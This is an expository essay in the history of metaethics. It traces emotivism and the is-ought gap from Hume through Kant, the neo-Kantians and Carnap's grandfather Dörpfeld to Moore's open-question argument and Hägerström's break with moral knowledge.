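# Emotivism and the is-ought gap: can value judgments rest on knowledge of facts?

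## Hume on reason, feeling and the word "ought"

Emotivism is a theory about value judgments, which are judgments that something is good, bad, right, wrong or beautiful, or that it ought to be done. Emotivists think that a person who says "cruelty is wrong" expresses an emotional attitude towards cruelty and states no fact about it. The is-ought gap is the thesis that no set of purely factual premises entails a conclusion about what ought to be. Philosophers commonly trace both ideas to the Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776). Both bear on whether someone who knew all the facts would thereby know what is good, or what to do.

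Suppose two people disagree about a hermit who fasts, does penance, keeps a vow of celibacy and sees nobody. One admires him, and the other thinks his way of life is a vice. At first they argue about facts, such as whether the fasting has damaged his health and whether his example has helped anyone. They then learn that the life has made him ill and unhappy and has done nobody else any good, and neither believes that a god will reward it. The admirer still admires him, because she thinks self-mastery is a fine thing whatever harm it does, and her opponent still does not. Hume agreed with the opponent. *Laying Down Hume's Law* (Hsueh Qu, 2019) recounts how he reclassified fasting, celibacy and the other "monkish virtues" as vices because they harm and displease both their possessor and other people.

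These two now agree on the ordinary facts, yet they still disagree. Their dispute may be what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* calls a conflict of belief, in which one of them has a false belief about a further fact, the worth of self-denial. Or it may be a clash of attitude, in which one is for the hermit's life and the other against it, and neither need be in error. An attitude here is any state of being for or against something, such as approval, desire or disgust. Philosophers call a state or statement cognitive if it represents how things are and can be true or false, and noncognitive otherwise. The question is whether the two people's remaining disagreement is cognitive.

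Four theories give different answers, and a plainer sentence than any about hermits will separate them.

| Theory | What a speaker does with "stealing is wrong" | Can it be true? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotivism | Expresses disapproval of stealing, much as a hiss would | No, and it cannot be false either |
| Subjectivism | States that she, or her group, disapproves of stealing | Yes, if she or the group does disapprove |
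| Error theory | Claims that stealing has a property, wrongness | It tries to state a fact, but no such facts exist, so it is false |
| Realism | Claims that stealing has a property, wrongness | Yes, and many such claims are true |

Emotivism and subjectivism are easy to confuse, since both make the speaker's feelings central. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* distinguishes them by noting that I can show my dislike of something by booing or by saying that I dislike it, but only the statement can be false. In the hermit case, if each party merely reports her own feelings, as subjectivism holds, both reports may be true and the disagreement disappears, whereas a boo and a cheer remain opposed. Emotivism is a form of noncognitivism, the view that value judgments express attitudes, wishes, commands or plans rather than beliefs. The other three theories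 in the table are all cognitivist.

### The argument from motivation

Hume's opponents were rationalists, who thought that reason discovers right and wrong much as it discovers truths of arithmetic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* explains that one of them, Samuel Clarke, thought it just as irrational to deny that killing an innocent person is wrong as to deny that three times three is nine.

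Hume prepared his answer in Book 2 of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), before turning to morals. In the section *Of the influencing motives of the will*, he divides reasoning into two kinds and looks for a motive in each. The first, demonstration, compares ideas, as in mathematics, but a merchant adds up his accounts only because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. The second finds causes and effects. It also depends on an existing interest, since learning that one thing causes another does not move us if we care about neither. Reason therefore directs an impulse that comes not from reason itself but from the prospect of pleasure or pain. Reason also cannot hold back a passion, because only a contrary impulse could do that, and reason cannot produce one.

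Hume also gives a different kind of argument, that no passion can be true or false, or contrary to reason. An idea is true if it agrees with the thing it copies and false if it doesn't, but a passion copies nothing. When he is angry, Hume writes, his anger refers to no other object, any more than his thirst or his height does. This is an odd claim, since anger is nearly always directed at somebody. On Hume's view, a man who prefers "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger" makes no error of reasoning. Hume does allow that reasoning can end a desire indirectly. If I want a fruit because I think it is delicious, and you convince me that it isn't, I stop wanting it. Strictly, though, only my opinion about the fruit was unreasonable.

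In Book 3, Hume, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, applies this result to morals:

1. Moral judgments influence our passions and actions. People refrain from what they think unjust and do what they think obligatory.
2. Reason alone has no influence on passions or actions.
3. Therefore moral judgments do not come from reason alone.

Charles Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought* (2011), rejects this inference, though Hume believed that no one would "deny the justness" of it. Moral opinions affect conduct, but they might do so with the help of a desire we already have. If a woman who wants to do her duty works out by reasoning what it is and then does it, her moral judgment has influenced her, yet it could have come entirely from reason. To exclude this case, the argument needs a much stronger opening premise, that moral judgments move us without the help of any prior desire.

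That stronger premise is close to what philosophers now call internalism, the thesis that anyone who sincerely judges an act right is thereby moved, to some degree, to do it. One argument for it is Qu's example of a sociopath who repeats that murder is wrong in the tone of someone remarking that the floor creaks. Qu concludes that the sociopath has made no moral evaluation at all. But the example persuades only those who already agree with that conclusion. Others will say that the sociopath knows murder is wrong and does not care.

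The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* raises further objections. Hume offers no support for the strong version of the opening premise. The claim that reason is inert also fits badly with an earlier part of the *Treatise*, where beliefs about future pleasure and pain seem to cause passions. And the inference relies on an unstated principle, that if one thing alone cannot produce an effect and another thing does produce it, then the first alone cannot produce the second. A match factory is a counterexample, because it cannot burn down a barn by itself, but it produces matches, which can if somebody strikes them.

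Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that moral judgments do not come from reasoning alone, and they could still be true or false. Beliefs about colour, for example, depend on sight as well as reasoning, yet they are true or false. Noncognitivism needs a different argument, which is that moral judgments motivate us by themselves and no belief does, so moral judgments are not beliefs. Many later noncognitivists have argued this way, but philosophers still dispute whether beliefs are unable to motivate us by themselves.

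### Wilful murder

Hume had another argument for the same conclusion. He held that the understanding can only compare ideas to find relations between them and infer matters of fact. So if the understanding discovers vice, vice must be either a relation or a matter of fact.

Hume uses the example of a tree to argue that immorality does not consist in relations. An oak drops a seed, and the sapling grows until it overshadows and kills its parent. Hume argues that this case contains every relation found in the murder of a parent, yet nobody blames the sapling. He foresees the reply that the sapling has no will, and answers that a will is only a different cause of the same relations. This answer is not convincing, because a rationalist can insist that being the effect of a will is the very relation that matters. Pigden, in *Snare’s Puzzle/Hume’s Purpose* (2010), calls this part of the case "rather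 lame and confused".

In the *Treatise*, Hume uses the example of a wilful murder to argue that vice is not a fact that reason can find in an act. If you examine the murder from every side, you find only passions, motives, volitions and thoughts. "The vice entirely escapes you, as long as you consider the object", Hume writes. You find it only when you look into "your own breast" and notice a sentiment of disapproval towards the act. That sentiment is a real fact, but it is about you, and you feel it rather than infer it. Hume compares vice and virtue to sounds, colours, heat and cold, which the science of his day located in the mind of the perceiver.

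Hume's search for vice among the facts works better as a challenge than as a proof. A realist like Clarke never expected to find wrongness as a separate item alongside the motives. Someone who thinks vice simply is a certain kind of motive, such as malice, will reply that Hume found it and failed to recognise it. The challenge is for both opponents to explain, without relying on their own disapproval of malice, why it should count against a person.

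According to Hume, the moral sentiment arises only when we consider a character "in general, without reference to our particular interest", so not every unpleasant feeling counts as disapproval. An enemy's courage is bad for us, but we may still esteem him for it. He notes that a man with a good ear can likewise admit that his enemy sings well.

Hume's text fits more than one of the four theories. When you call an action vicious, he writes, "you mean nothing, but that" your nature gives you a feeling of blame when you contemplate it. Taken literally, this is subjectivism, since the speaker states a fact about herself. A few pages later he sounds more like an emotivist, holding that morality is "more properly felt than judg'd of" and that we do not infer that a character is virtuous from the fact that it pleases us, because the feeling itself is our praise. Elsewhere, in a passage that Pigden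 quotes, he defines virtue as whatever quality gives a spectator "the pleasing sentiment of approbation", and proposes to find out by observation which qualities do so. This makes a virtue something like a colour, a disposition to produce a certain response in suitable observers. Pigden points out that no one credits Hume with a noncognitive theory of colours, which suggests that this account of virtue need not be noncognitive either.

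The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four main interpretations of Hume that have real support in the text. In one of them, the feeling of approval and the moral belief are separate states, and only the belief can be true. Richard Joyce, in *Expressivism, motivation internalism, and Hume*, thinks that well-chosen quotations can make Hume into almost anything, and that Hume's position may be indeterminate in modern terms. That seems right, because Hume was explaining how people come to praise and blame, while the modern labels mostly classify what moral sentences mean.

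The choice of interpretation still matters. If a virtue is whatever unbiased spectators approve of, an observer with no feelings of its own could in principle learn which traits are virtues by studying the spectators. But if a moral judgment is the feeling itself, or an expression of it, the same observer would learn a great deal about human approval without making a moral judgment.

### From "is" to "ought"

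Hume ends the same section of the *Treatise* with an added observation, which later philosophers developed into the is-ought gap. He has noticed that writers on morals begin in the ordinary way, by proving the existence of God or describing human affairs. They then use "ought" instead of "is" in every sentence, without announcing the change. The new word expresses "some new relation or affirmation". Hume asks these writers to explain how they can deduce this relation from others that are entirely different, which "seems altogether inconceivable".

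Motivation plays no part in this. Set out in steps, the argument concerns only what follows from what:

1. The premises state only what is or is not so.
2. "Ought" expresses a relation that appears in none of them.
3. A valid deduction puts nothing into its conclusion that its premises lack.
4. Therefore no conclusion about what ought to be follows by deduction from those premises.

From "fasting is making the hermit ill" one cannot deduce "he ought to stop fasting" without some such premise as "people ought not to make themselves ill". Hume does not state the general rule about deduction. Pigden explains why he had no need to: it was a commonplace of eighteenth-century logic. (Logicians have since found exceptions to it, and have proved narrower versions.)

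For a long time almost everyone read the paragraph as a ban on all deductions from "is" to "ought", and many still call the ban Hume's Law. In 1959 Alasdair MacIntyre objected that Hume makes such inferences himself, as when he observes that the monkish virtues are useless and disagreeable and concludes that they are vices. On MacIntyre's reading, which Qu labels "Hume's Challenge", Hume is demanding an explanation of the step that other moralists fail to give and that he can give because he bases morality on human sentiment. Hume's cautious wording fits this reading well, since he writes that the deduction "seems" inconceivable and asks only for a reason.

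Qu defends the ban. Hume also politely invites his opponents to produce their reasoning when he discusses induction, the inference from past cases to future ones, and there he clearly thinks they have none. Hume also claims that attention to the point would "subvert all the vulgar systems of morality", which is too strong a phrase for a request that authors fill in a missing step. His inference about the monkish virtues has a moral premise as well as a factual one, because he had already laid down a principle about which qualities count as merits. MacIntyre had considered this reply and rejected it because he thought such a principle was only a compressed definition. Qu answers that accepting the principle brings an aversion to the traits in question, as a moral judgment should.

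I think Hume's wording alone supports the reading that he bans deriving an "ought" from an "is", and his probable target strengthens the case for it.

According to Pigden, Hume was targeting the many philosophers of his time who hoped to prove moral truths with the rigour of geometry. John Locke, for example, thought that one could derive the rules of conduct from the ideas of God and of human beings as rational creatures. If no "ought" follows from premises of that kind, Locke's project fails, and Hume was right to use the word "subvert". Locke also claimed that "where there is no property there is no injustice" is as certain as anything in Euclid. Hume later replied that this merely spells out a definition of "injustice".

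The scope of the ban remains uncertain. Qu extends it from deduction to every legitimate inference, including probable ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some interpreters in the opposite camp think Hume requires feeling only for the original discovery of virtue and vice. On their reading, once people have the concepts, they may infer that a trait is a virtue from its effects on observers.

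Pigden also distinguishes inferences that are valid by their logical form from those guaranteed by the meanings of their words. "Fritz is a bachelor, so Fritz has no wife" is of the second kind, because the meaning of "bachelor" guarantees the conclusion. Hume's point about deduction leaves open whether moral words have definitions that would allow similar steps from facts to values. Hume can hardly have meant to rule out such definitions, since he himself defined virtue by the responses of spectators.

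### Why a believer in moral facts can accept the gap

If emotivism is true, the is-ought gap follows easily, because true premises in a valid argument guarantee a true conclusion, and an expression of feeling cannot be true. Many twentieth-century philosophers hoped to argue in the other direction, using the gap as evidence that moral judgments state no facts.

A rationalist can agree that no "ought" follows from an "is" and still be a cognitivist, if he starts with an "ought" among his axioms and thinks that it states a fact. Clarke, as Pigden notes, seems to have been content to take some moral propositions as basic. Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid held that some necessary moral principles are self-evident to ordinary people, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid’s Ethics*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Cognitivism in Ethics* is therefore wrong to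 list the rejection of Hume's Law as a mark of cognitivist theories in general.

An emotivist might make the weaker claim that emotivism best explains the gap. Pigden replies that premises that never mention hedgehogs don't entail any conclusion about hedgehogs, except in an empty way, yet nobody infers that talk of hedgehogs expresses emotion. The general rule that deduction adds no new content fully explains both this gap and the one for "ought", without a theory of moral language.

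The is-ought gap works against Locke, who wanted to derive duties from premises that contained none. It does not work against Clarke, so there Hume had to rely on his examples of the sapling and the murder, and on his claim that reason alone moves no one to act.

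## Kant on knowledge, duty and taste

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) denied Hume's claim that reason alone moves no one to act. He thought we can work out what we ought to do by reasoning, and that this knowledge can move us to do it, so he was not an emotivist. Emotivism still has roots in his work. The limits he set on factual knowledge exclude any "ought", and in his account of beauty, a value judgment rests on a feeling and is not knowledge.

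### The limits of knowledge

We seem to know that every event has a cause, although nobody has examined every event. Kant wanted to explain how we can know such a thing in advance. In the preface to the second edition of his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1787), he compares his method with that of Copernicus, who could not make sense of the movements of the stars until he supposed that the spectator was moving. Kant tried supposing that objects must conform to our way of knowing, whereas earlier philosophers had assumed that our knowledge must conform to its objects. If the human mind orders everything it experiences into causes and effects, we can be certain that any event we meet will have a cause. But this certainty covers only things as we experience them. Kant calls knowledge of what is the case "theoretical", and we have no theoretical knowledge of things as they are in themselves.

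The limit affects morality as well as theology. Kant argues that within experience we can know only what is, has been or will be. It makes no more sense to ask what ought to happen in nature than to ask what properties a circle ought to have. In his example, a malicious lie throws a community into confusion. An investigator can trace the lie to a bad upbringing, bad company and a temperament insensitive to shame. If she knew the liar's character completely, she could have predicted the lie with certainty. Yet she could not infer from her explanation that he ought to have told the truth. Kant holds that no number of natural impulses can make an action someone's duty, even if they make the person want to do it.

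Hume asked how anyone could deduce an "ought" from premises that contain none. Kant goes further and holds that "ought" has no meaning at all while we consider only the course of nature. In another way he claims less, because he separates duties only from the facts of experience, and he did not think that experience is all there is. He writes in the same preface that theoretical reason leaves an empty space beyond experience, which we are free to fill, if we can, "by means of practical data".

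Practical reason is reason applied to deciding what to do. Near the end of the *Critique*, Kant says it gives us laws in the form of imperatives, which state what ought to happen "although perhaps it never does happen". Some imperatives are only advice. A shopkeeper who wants to keep his customers should charge them all the same fair price, but this rule gives him no reason to be fair if he can cheat without losing trade. The moral law requires him to charge fairly regardless of what he wants. Kant's test for such a law, in outline, is whether the shopkeeper could will that everyone act on his principle.

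For Kant, moral laws take the form of commands because human beings have inclinations that pull against reason. A perfect will, such as God's, would follow reason without resistance, so "ought" does not apply to it. Commands like "charge a fair price" are neither true nor false, and Rudolf Carnap, the logical positivist, later argued that value statements are commands in disguise. Kant, by contrast, called the moral imperatives objective laws and thought that anyone who reasons properly will recognise them.

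### Beauty

Kant published his third *Critique*, on the power of judgment, in 1790. Its opening part, the *Analytic of the Beautiful*, comes closest to emotivism. Kant writes that a judgment of taste, such as "this rose is beautiful", is "not a cognitive judgement", because the person who makes it refers the rose to her own feeling of pleasure. In his example, when I see that a meadow is green, I perceive something in the meadow. When the green pleases me, my pleasure gives me no knowledge of the meadow or, Kant adds, of myself. A judgment of taste is therefore hard to read as a statement about the speaker's feelings, which is how subjectivists would read it.

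For Kant, calling something beautiful is also more than liking it. A man who says that Canary wine is agreeable will accept the correction that it is agreeable to him, but it would be ridiculous to defend a poem or a building as "beautiful for me". Whoever calls a thing beautiful demands that others share the delight, and accuses them of lacking taste if they do not. He cannot prove them wrong, though, because nobody lets a rule or an argument settle whether a dress or a flower is beautiful.

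Kant has to explain how a mere feeling could justify such a demand. His explanation runs roughly as follows:

1. Delight in beauty is disinterested. I can find a palace beautiful without wanting to own it, and without caring whether it exists.
2. I therefore find nothing peculiar to me that would account for my delight, and I take it to have a basis that everyone shares.
3. That basis is a "free play" of imagination and understanding, the two powers that anyone needs in order to know anything. They work together in harmony as I look, without applying any definite concept, and I feel the harmony as pleasure.
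4. Since everyone has these powers, everyone ought to feel the pleasure.

This explanation has two weak points. My delight may have a private cause that I fail to find, such as a forgotten association from childhood. And if the powers we use in all knowledge are enough to produce the pleasure, it is hard to see why not every object we can know is beautiful. Without a better explanation, a judgment of taste amounts to a feeling and an unsupported demand that others share it. Emotivists later described moral judgments in much the same way.

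Kant separated morality from taste. He says that to call something good, I must have a concept of what it is meant to be, but I can enjoy a flower or a tangle of ornamental lines without one. He adds that people attribute objective worth to what they call good. Kant therefore combined a cognitive account of duty with a noncognitive, or nearly noncognitive, account of beauty.

### Can pure reason move the will?

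If only desires can move us to act, duties that hold whatever we want are of little use. *Reason in its Practical Application* (Elizondo, 2013) reconstructs how Kant thought a judgment could move us. When a mouse sees a piece of cheese, the sight gives it pleasure, and the pleasure produces a desire to eat. Similarly, a woman might tell a friend a joke simply because she loves the sound of his laughter. But she might also tell it because she judges that it would be good to cheer him up, and then, on Kant's view, the judgment itself produces the desire. This differs from Hume's view, on which reasoning starts from a desire and serves it.

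Kant can agree with Hume that believing umbrellas keep off the rain won't move someone who doesn't mind getting wet. On his view, only practical judgments, which concern what it would be good to do, can move us by themselves. An obvious objection is that people often judge that they should do something and feel no impulse to do it. Elizondo replies on Kant's behalf that in these cases something has interfered with the normal working of the will, and that no extra ingredient was missing. This makes Kant's theory difficult to test, because he can attribute every judgment that fails to move someone to interference. Hume's theory is difficult to test for a similar reason, since his followers can attribute the effect of any judgment that does move someone to a desire that nobody noticed.

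Elizondo also argues that, for Kant, practical judgments are knowledge when they succeed. Someone who judges that she should keep a promise judges the choice to keep it to be good, and her judgment is true if that choice is good. She expects others to agree because the judgment is true. Elizondo notes that judgments of beauty are different because we demand agreement even though the demand rests on our own pleasure rather than on a feature of the object.

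According to Elizondo, Kant assumed that reason can move the will and never tried to prove it to Hume. He asked only whether pure reason can do so, without help from any feeling. To answer this, he relied on our awareness of duty. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) he imagines a prince who orders a man, on pain of death, to give false evidence against someone honest. The man may not be sure that he would refuse, but he will admit that he could, and he knows that he could because he knows that he ought to. Kant calls the consciousness of the moral law a "fact of reason", and holds that no argument from experience or theory can prove the law.

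A follower of Hume can accept everything the man thinks and explain it by his horror of betraying an innocent person. Kant would answer that the duty would remain if the horror were absent. That may be so, but Hume would deny that the man could then act on the duty, and the example doesn't show that he could.

### An "ought" from an "is"

Most readers take Kant to have accepted the is-ought gap. Marshall (2017), in *Kant’s derivation of the moral ‘ought’ from a metaphysical ‘is’*, proposes that he rejected it, though he claims only that this reading is defensible and does not rank it above its rivals. Suppose that Anna has promised to repay a loan and would rather keep the money. On Marshall's reading, Kant could argue like this:

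1. "Anna ought to repay the loan" means that Anna would repay it if her reason determined her will, as it can, and as it would if nothing else influenced her.
2. If Anna's reason determined her will in this way, she would repay the loan.
3. Therefore Anna ought to repay the loan.

The second premise contains no "ought". It is purely factual if the words "reason" and "will" carry no evaluation, unlike "wisdom", which names something good by definition. Marshall thinks they carry none. Kant describes reason as the power to draw inferences and to derive particular cases from general principles, and the will as a kind of causality that rational beings have. He also asks what reason is worth and blames it for the illusions of metaphysics, which would be odd if reason were good by definition. On this reading, the statement that Anna ought to repay describes a conflict of motives in her. Kant compares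 an error of judgment to the path of a moving body that a second force has pushed off its straight line, and Marshall suggests that the will works similarly.

The evidence for the first premise is Kant's explanations of "ought". In the *Critique of Practical Reason* he writes that the word means that the action "would without fail take place" if reason completely determined the will. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) he says the moral "ought" is strictly speaking a "will" that holds for any rational being whose reason is unhindered. The English philosopher G. E. Moore had already found a similar doctrine in Kant and attacked it in "Metaphysical Ethics", a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). Moore objected that if "ought" refers to what a free will wills, nothing ought to be done unless such a will exists. Marshall replies that Kant would have accepted this consequence.

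Kant does insist that we cannot learn what ought to happen from what happens. Marshall answers that "what happens" refers to events in experience, and that Kant did not think we find reason in experience. This makes the reading consistent with Kant's claim, but it also limits how the derivation can be used. The investigator who explained the lie could not establish the second premise by studying the liar. Analysing the word "ought" would not help her either, because Marshall thinks she would still need Kant's test of universal principles to find out what reason requires of the liar.

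The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard rejects the claim that the second premise is purely factual. In a passage Marshall cites, she describes the laws of the intelligible world, the world beyond experience to which Kant assigns reason, as "normative through and through". Elizondo's account of the mind gives her some support. He holds that, for Kant, mental powers have functions and therefore standards of success. Cognition, for example, succeeds when it is accurate. If reason has such standards, then to say what Anna would do if reason determined her will may already be to say what she would do if she got things right. Marshall admits that Kant often describes reason in terms of its purposes, but he leaves the issue aside.

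Even if both premises are factual, the argument faces another difficulty. Anna may grant that she would repay the loan if reason determined her will, but ask why that matters, since she would keep the money if greed determined it. Marshall would say that she has not fully grasped the word "ought", much as someone with no clear idea of politeness may wonder whether an obvious gaffe is a gaffe. He also notes that Kant identifies reason with a person's proper self. But this does not explain why the proper self should have authority over greed, and "people ought to follow their proper selves" is the kind of premise the derivation was meant to avoid. If Marshall is right about Kant, the argument therefore depends entirely on the definition of "ought".

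Korsgaard thinks that disputes of this sort miss the point of moral philosophy. In a 2003 essay she wrote that "realism and expressivism are both true in their way", but that expressivism is true in a way that makes it boring. Expressivism, the modern successor of emotivism, holds that moral judgments express attitudes, plans or commitments. For Korsgaard, a moral concept stands for the solution to a practical problem. People who produce things together need to decide how to share them, and "just" is their word for whatever settles this properly. A realist may point out that the word then refers to something, and an expressivist may point out that anyone who uses it commits herself to acting accordingly. Korsgaard can agree with both, because neither point solves the problem of how to share. She still rejects the stronger form of realism, which holds that moral judgments describe moral facts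 that are there for us to discover.

Hussain and Shah (2012), in *Metaethics and Its Discontents*, argue that Korsgaard has not got beyond the old theories. They distinguish the question of which arrangements are just from the question of what a person is doing when she thinks an arrangement just, and hold that an answer to the first is compatible with both realist and expressivist answers to the second. Elizondo objects instead that Korsgaard gives up the idea of moral knowledge only because she assumes that all knowledge is theoretical. He reports that Allan Gibbard, a leading expressivist, counts her as an expressivist too. A philosopher can evidently keep Kant's idea of practical reason and still end up close to the noncognitivists.

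### Two routes into the twentieth century

One route from Kant to the emotivists ran through German universities. Hermann Lotze (1817–1881) argued that things exist and events happen, whereas a true proposition "holds", or is valid. Pythagoras's theorem, for example, has no location and would hold even if nobody had thought of it. Wilhelm Windelband (1848–1915) and Heinrich Rickert (1863–1936), two leaders of the revival of Kant known as neo-Kantianism, extended this idea to values. On their view, goodness and beauty hold but do not exist in the way that stones and feelings do.

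Windelband compared the sentences "this thing is white" and "this thing is good". They have the same grammar, but he thought the second expresses the approval of the person judging and adds nothing to our description of the thing. This is close to emotivism, which Windelband avoided by holding that some approvals are subject to norms valid for everyone. Rickert went further and made factual knowledge depend on value, since he thought that to judge something true is to acknowledge that one ought to affirm it. On his view, anyone who gave up valid values would have to give up factual knowledge too.

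*Carnap's Noncognitivism* (2024) records that Carnap attended classes given by Rickert and by another neo-Kantian, Bruno Bauch. He and the other logical positivists rejected this kind of validity. To defend it, a philosopher would have to treat value judgments as synthetic a priori, Kant's term for truths that we know independently of experience and that do not merely spell out the meanings of words. The positivists denied that there are any such truths, and without valid norms, only the approval remains of Windelband's analysis.

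The other route began with Johann Friedrich Herbart (1776–1841), who held Kant's former chair at Königsberg. Herbart made ethics a branch of aesthetics. He thought we approve or disapprove of relations between wills much as a trained ear approves or disapproves of musical intervals. One of his followers was the educationist Friedrich Wilhelm Dörpfeld, Carnap's grandfather. In *On Ethics* (1895), Dörpfeld argued that nobody can reach a moral judgment by induction, deduction or metaphysics. He held that such judgments rest on "a certain feeling", which arises in an observer whose view is not clouded by personal interest or partisan sympathy, and that we should trust only that feeling.

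Dörpfeld was devout, but he criticised the church for basing ethics on theology, because young people who came to doubt the dogmas might also lose their morals. His daughter Anna, Carnap's mother, taught her children at home in this spirit and read to them from the book. Dörpfeld took impartial feelings to be the voice of God, which must be the same in everyone, so he did not expect them to conflict. Carnap kept the idea of impartial feeling without assuming that everyone's would agree, so he held that two people could share all their beliefs, reason perfectly and still differ in their values.

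Historians disagree about where emotivism came from, and so about how much of it came from Kant. *Carnap's Noncognitivism* argues that Carnap very likely derived his main claims about values from Dörpfeld, two by agreeing with him and one by opposing him, though it allows for many other influences. Alasdair MacIntyre, in *After Virtue* (1981), instead emphasised the role of Moore's pupils at Cambridge.

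The case for Dörpfeld's influence on Carnap is good but partly circumstantial. Carnap reread the book in 1920, nine years before he first set out his mature position in a lecture, and his autobiography names his grandfather as a model from childhood. But Hume had also based moral judgment on a feeling that arises when we set our own interests aside, so the similarity between Dörpfeld's and Carnap's doctrines proves little by itself. Even if Dörpfeld did influence Carnap, it is unclear whether that influence came from Kant. Herbart called himself a Kantian, but he rejected Kant's view that moral commands come from reason and built his ethics on something more like Kant's theory of taste. Kant's clearest influence on the positivists is the limit on knowledge, since they could have found the appeal to feeling in Hume.

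### Kant without practical reason

Suppose a philosopher accepts Kant's limits on knowledge but doesn't believe that pure reason can issue laws or move the will. "Ought" then has no place among the facts of experience and no source in reason. Kant's remarks suggest feeling as another source. He observes in a footnote to the *Critique of Pure Reason* that all practical concepts relate, at least indirectly, to pleasure and pain, and that feeling "lies outside our whole faculty of knowledge". If moral judgments rest on feeling alone, they are not knowledge and become much like judgments of taste. People can still command the shopkeeper to be fair and demand that everyone agree with them, but they can no longer appeal to a reason that he shares with them regardless of what he wants.

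This position fits error theory as well as emotivism. Kant thought that without God and a future life we would have to regard the moral laws as "empty figments of the brain". An error theorist could say the same about morality without practical reason, because no binding law would then support the judgment that lying is wrong. Emotivism requires a further premise, that people who call lying wrong are not trying to state a fact. The Swedish philosopher Axel Hägerström, who had published a long study of Kant's ethics in 1902, argued for that premise in 1911.

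## Moore and Hägerström, 1903 to 1912

Hume's observation about deduction left open a step from facts to values through a definition, such as "good" means "pleasant". In 1903 G. E. Moore argued that no definition of this kind is correct. He concluded that goodness is a real property that no science could study. In 1911 Axel Hägerström, working independently of Moore in Uppsala, concluded that goodness is not a property.

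### The open question

Moore gives his argument in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica*. Applied to the proposal that "good" means "pleasant", it runs like this:

1. If "good" means "pleasant", then to ask whether a pleasant thing is good is only to ask whether a pleasant thing is pleasant.
2. Nobody who understands the word "pleasant" can doubt that a pleasant thing is pleasant.
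3. People who understand both words can doubt whether a pleasant thing is good. A man who enjoys seeing his rival humiliated may wonder whether his enjoyment is a good thing.
4. Therefore "good" does not mean "pleasant".

Moore also considered a subtler definition, that the good is whatever we desire to desire. We can still ask whether it is good to desire to desire something. Moore thought it obvious that this is not the more complicated question of whether we desire to desire to desire to desire it. He expected every other definition to fail in the same way, and concluded that "good" stands for something simple, with no parts for a definition to list. He allowed that everything we desire to desire might in fact be good, and denied only that this is what we mean by calling it good.

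Bertrand Russell soon used the argument against Moore. *Principia Ethica* defines what we ought to do as whatever will produce the most good. Russell pointed out that someone who says we ought to produce the most good does not mean merely that what produces the most good produces the most good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore’s Moral Philosophy* (2005), Moore conceded the point and treated "ought" as a separate concept.

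Some critics think the argument begs the question, because a person who really believes that "good" means "pleasant" will deny that there is room for doubt. Moore could answer that "pleasure is good" doesn't look like "pleasure is pleasure". But a correct definition can surprise us. A child may use the word "circle" well for years before learning that all the points on a circle are equally far from its centre. Moore's defenders reply that our doubts about a correct definition fade once we have understood it, whereas people continue to dispute whether pleasure is good however much they reflect. This reply is fair, but it makes the argument depend on a prediction about what people will continue to doubt.

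The standard objection to Moore's argument since the 1970s is that two words can differ in meaning and still name the same property. Someone can know that a glass contains water and sensibly ask whether it contains H2O, even though being water and being H2O are the same property. Goodness and pleasantness might likewise be the same property. Moore missed this possibility because he did not distinguish a concept from the property it stands for.

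Moore's defenders deny that goodness is like water. Derek Parfit argued that our idea of water, as whatever stuff explains the behaviour of what we find in lakes and rivers, has a gap that chemists filled, and that our idea of goodness has no such gap. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagined two worlds in which different properties explain what people call "good". If "good" worked like "water", a speaker in one world who called something good would not contradict a speaker in the other who denied it, since they would be talking about different properties. Yet they do seem to disagree. This example supports emotivism at least as much as it supports Moore's view, because the word may express the same attitude in both worlds.

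The comparison with water also does little to help deduce values from facts. Chemists identified water with H2O by studying samples that everyone agreed were water. To identify goodness with a natural property in this way, we would first have to agree on which things are good, and that would require value judgments.

### From non-natural facts to none

Moore thought goodness was a non-natural property. He wrote that goodness, like numbers, has "being" but does not exist. He thought we know the basic truths about it by intuition, meaning only that we do not infer them from anything else, and he admitted that our intuitions can be mistaken.

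Moore's readers could accept the argument and reject this conclusion. If "good" names no natural property, and there are no properties of any other kind, then "good" names nothing. Moore had considered the possibility that the word has no meaning, and had dismissed it because everyone understands the question "Is this good?" But "hurrah" and "please" have meanings without naming properties. In his early work he seems to have known only the theory that a moral judgment reports someone's feelings. He rejected that theory in *Ethics* (1912) because it implies that moral disagreement is impossible, an objection that does not apply to emotivism.

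Noncognitivists could also explain why the question stays open. If, as Hume held, calling a thing good involves being moved towards it, no purely factual description can mean the same, because a person can accept the description and remain unmoved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a follower of Moore could adopt this explanation too, by adding that truths about goodness are the only truths that move us by themselves. Moore did not add this. He thought that our will is nearly always engaged when we judge a thing good, but that there are exceptions.

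The open-question argument therefore gives no reason to choose emotivism over Moore's own view. It supports the denial of moral facts only when combined with the premise that there are no non-natural properties. Many twentieth-century philosophers found that premise easier to believe than Moore's account of goodness.

### Hägerström's break with moral knowledge

Hägerström (1868–1939) came from a family of Lutheran pastors. The English philosopher C. D. Broad writes in *Memoir of Axel Hagerstrom* that, as a small boy, Hägerström put his hand into the fire to find out what hell would be like. He went to Uppsala in 1886 to train for the church but soon turned to philosophy, and in 1902 he published an 850-page study of Kant's ethics. Wedberg (1967) writes in *Hägerström, Axel (1868–1939)* that Hägerström took from Kant the view that metaphysics is impossible, and went further by rejecting things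 in themselves altogether. This removed the space beyond experience that Kant had kept open for morality.

Hägerström was slow to give up the belief that moral knowledge is possible. Thomas Mautner, in Hans Larsson Samfundet's *Insikt och handling* (2000), shows that in 1898 Hägerström still expected philosophy to discover the ultimate goal of human action, and that he still gave ethics a similar task in his lectures of autumn 1906. Mautner dates the change to early 1907, when Hägerström began to insist that a scholar can study moral ideas without endorsing any, just as a scholar can study a religion without believing in it.

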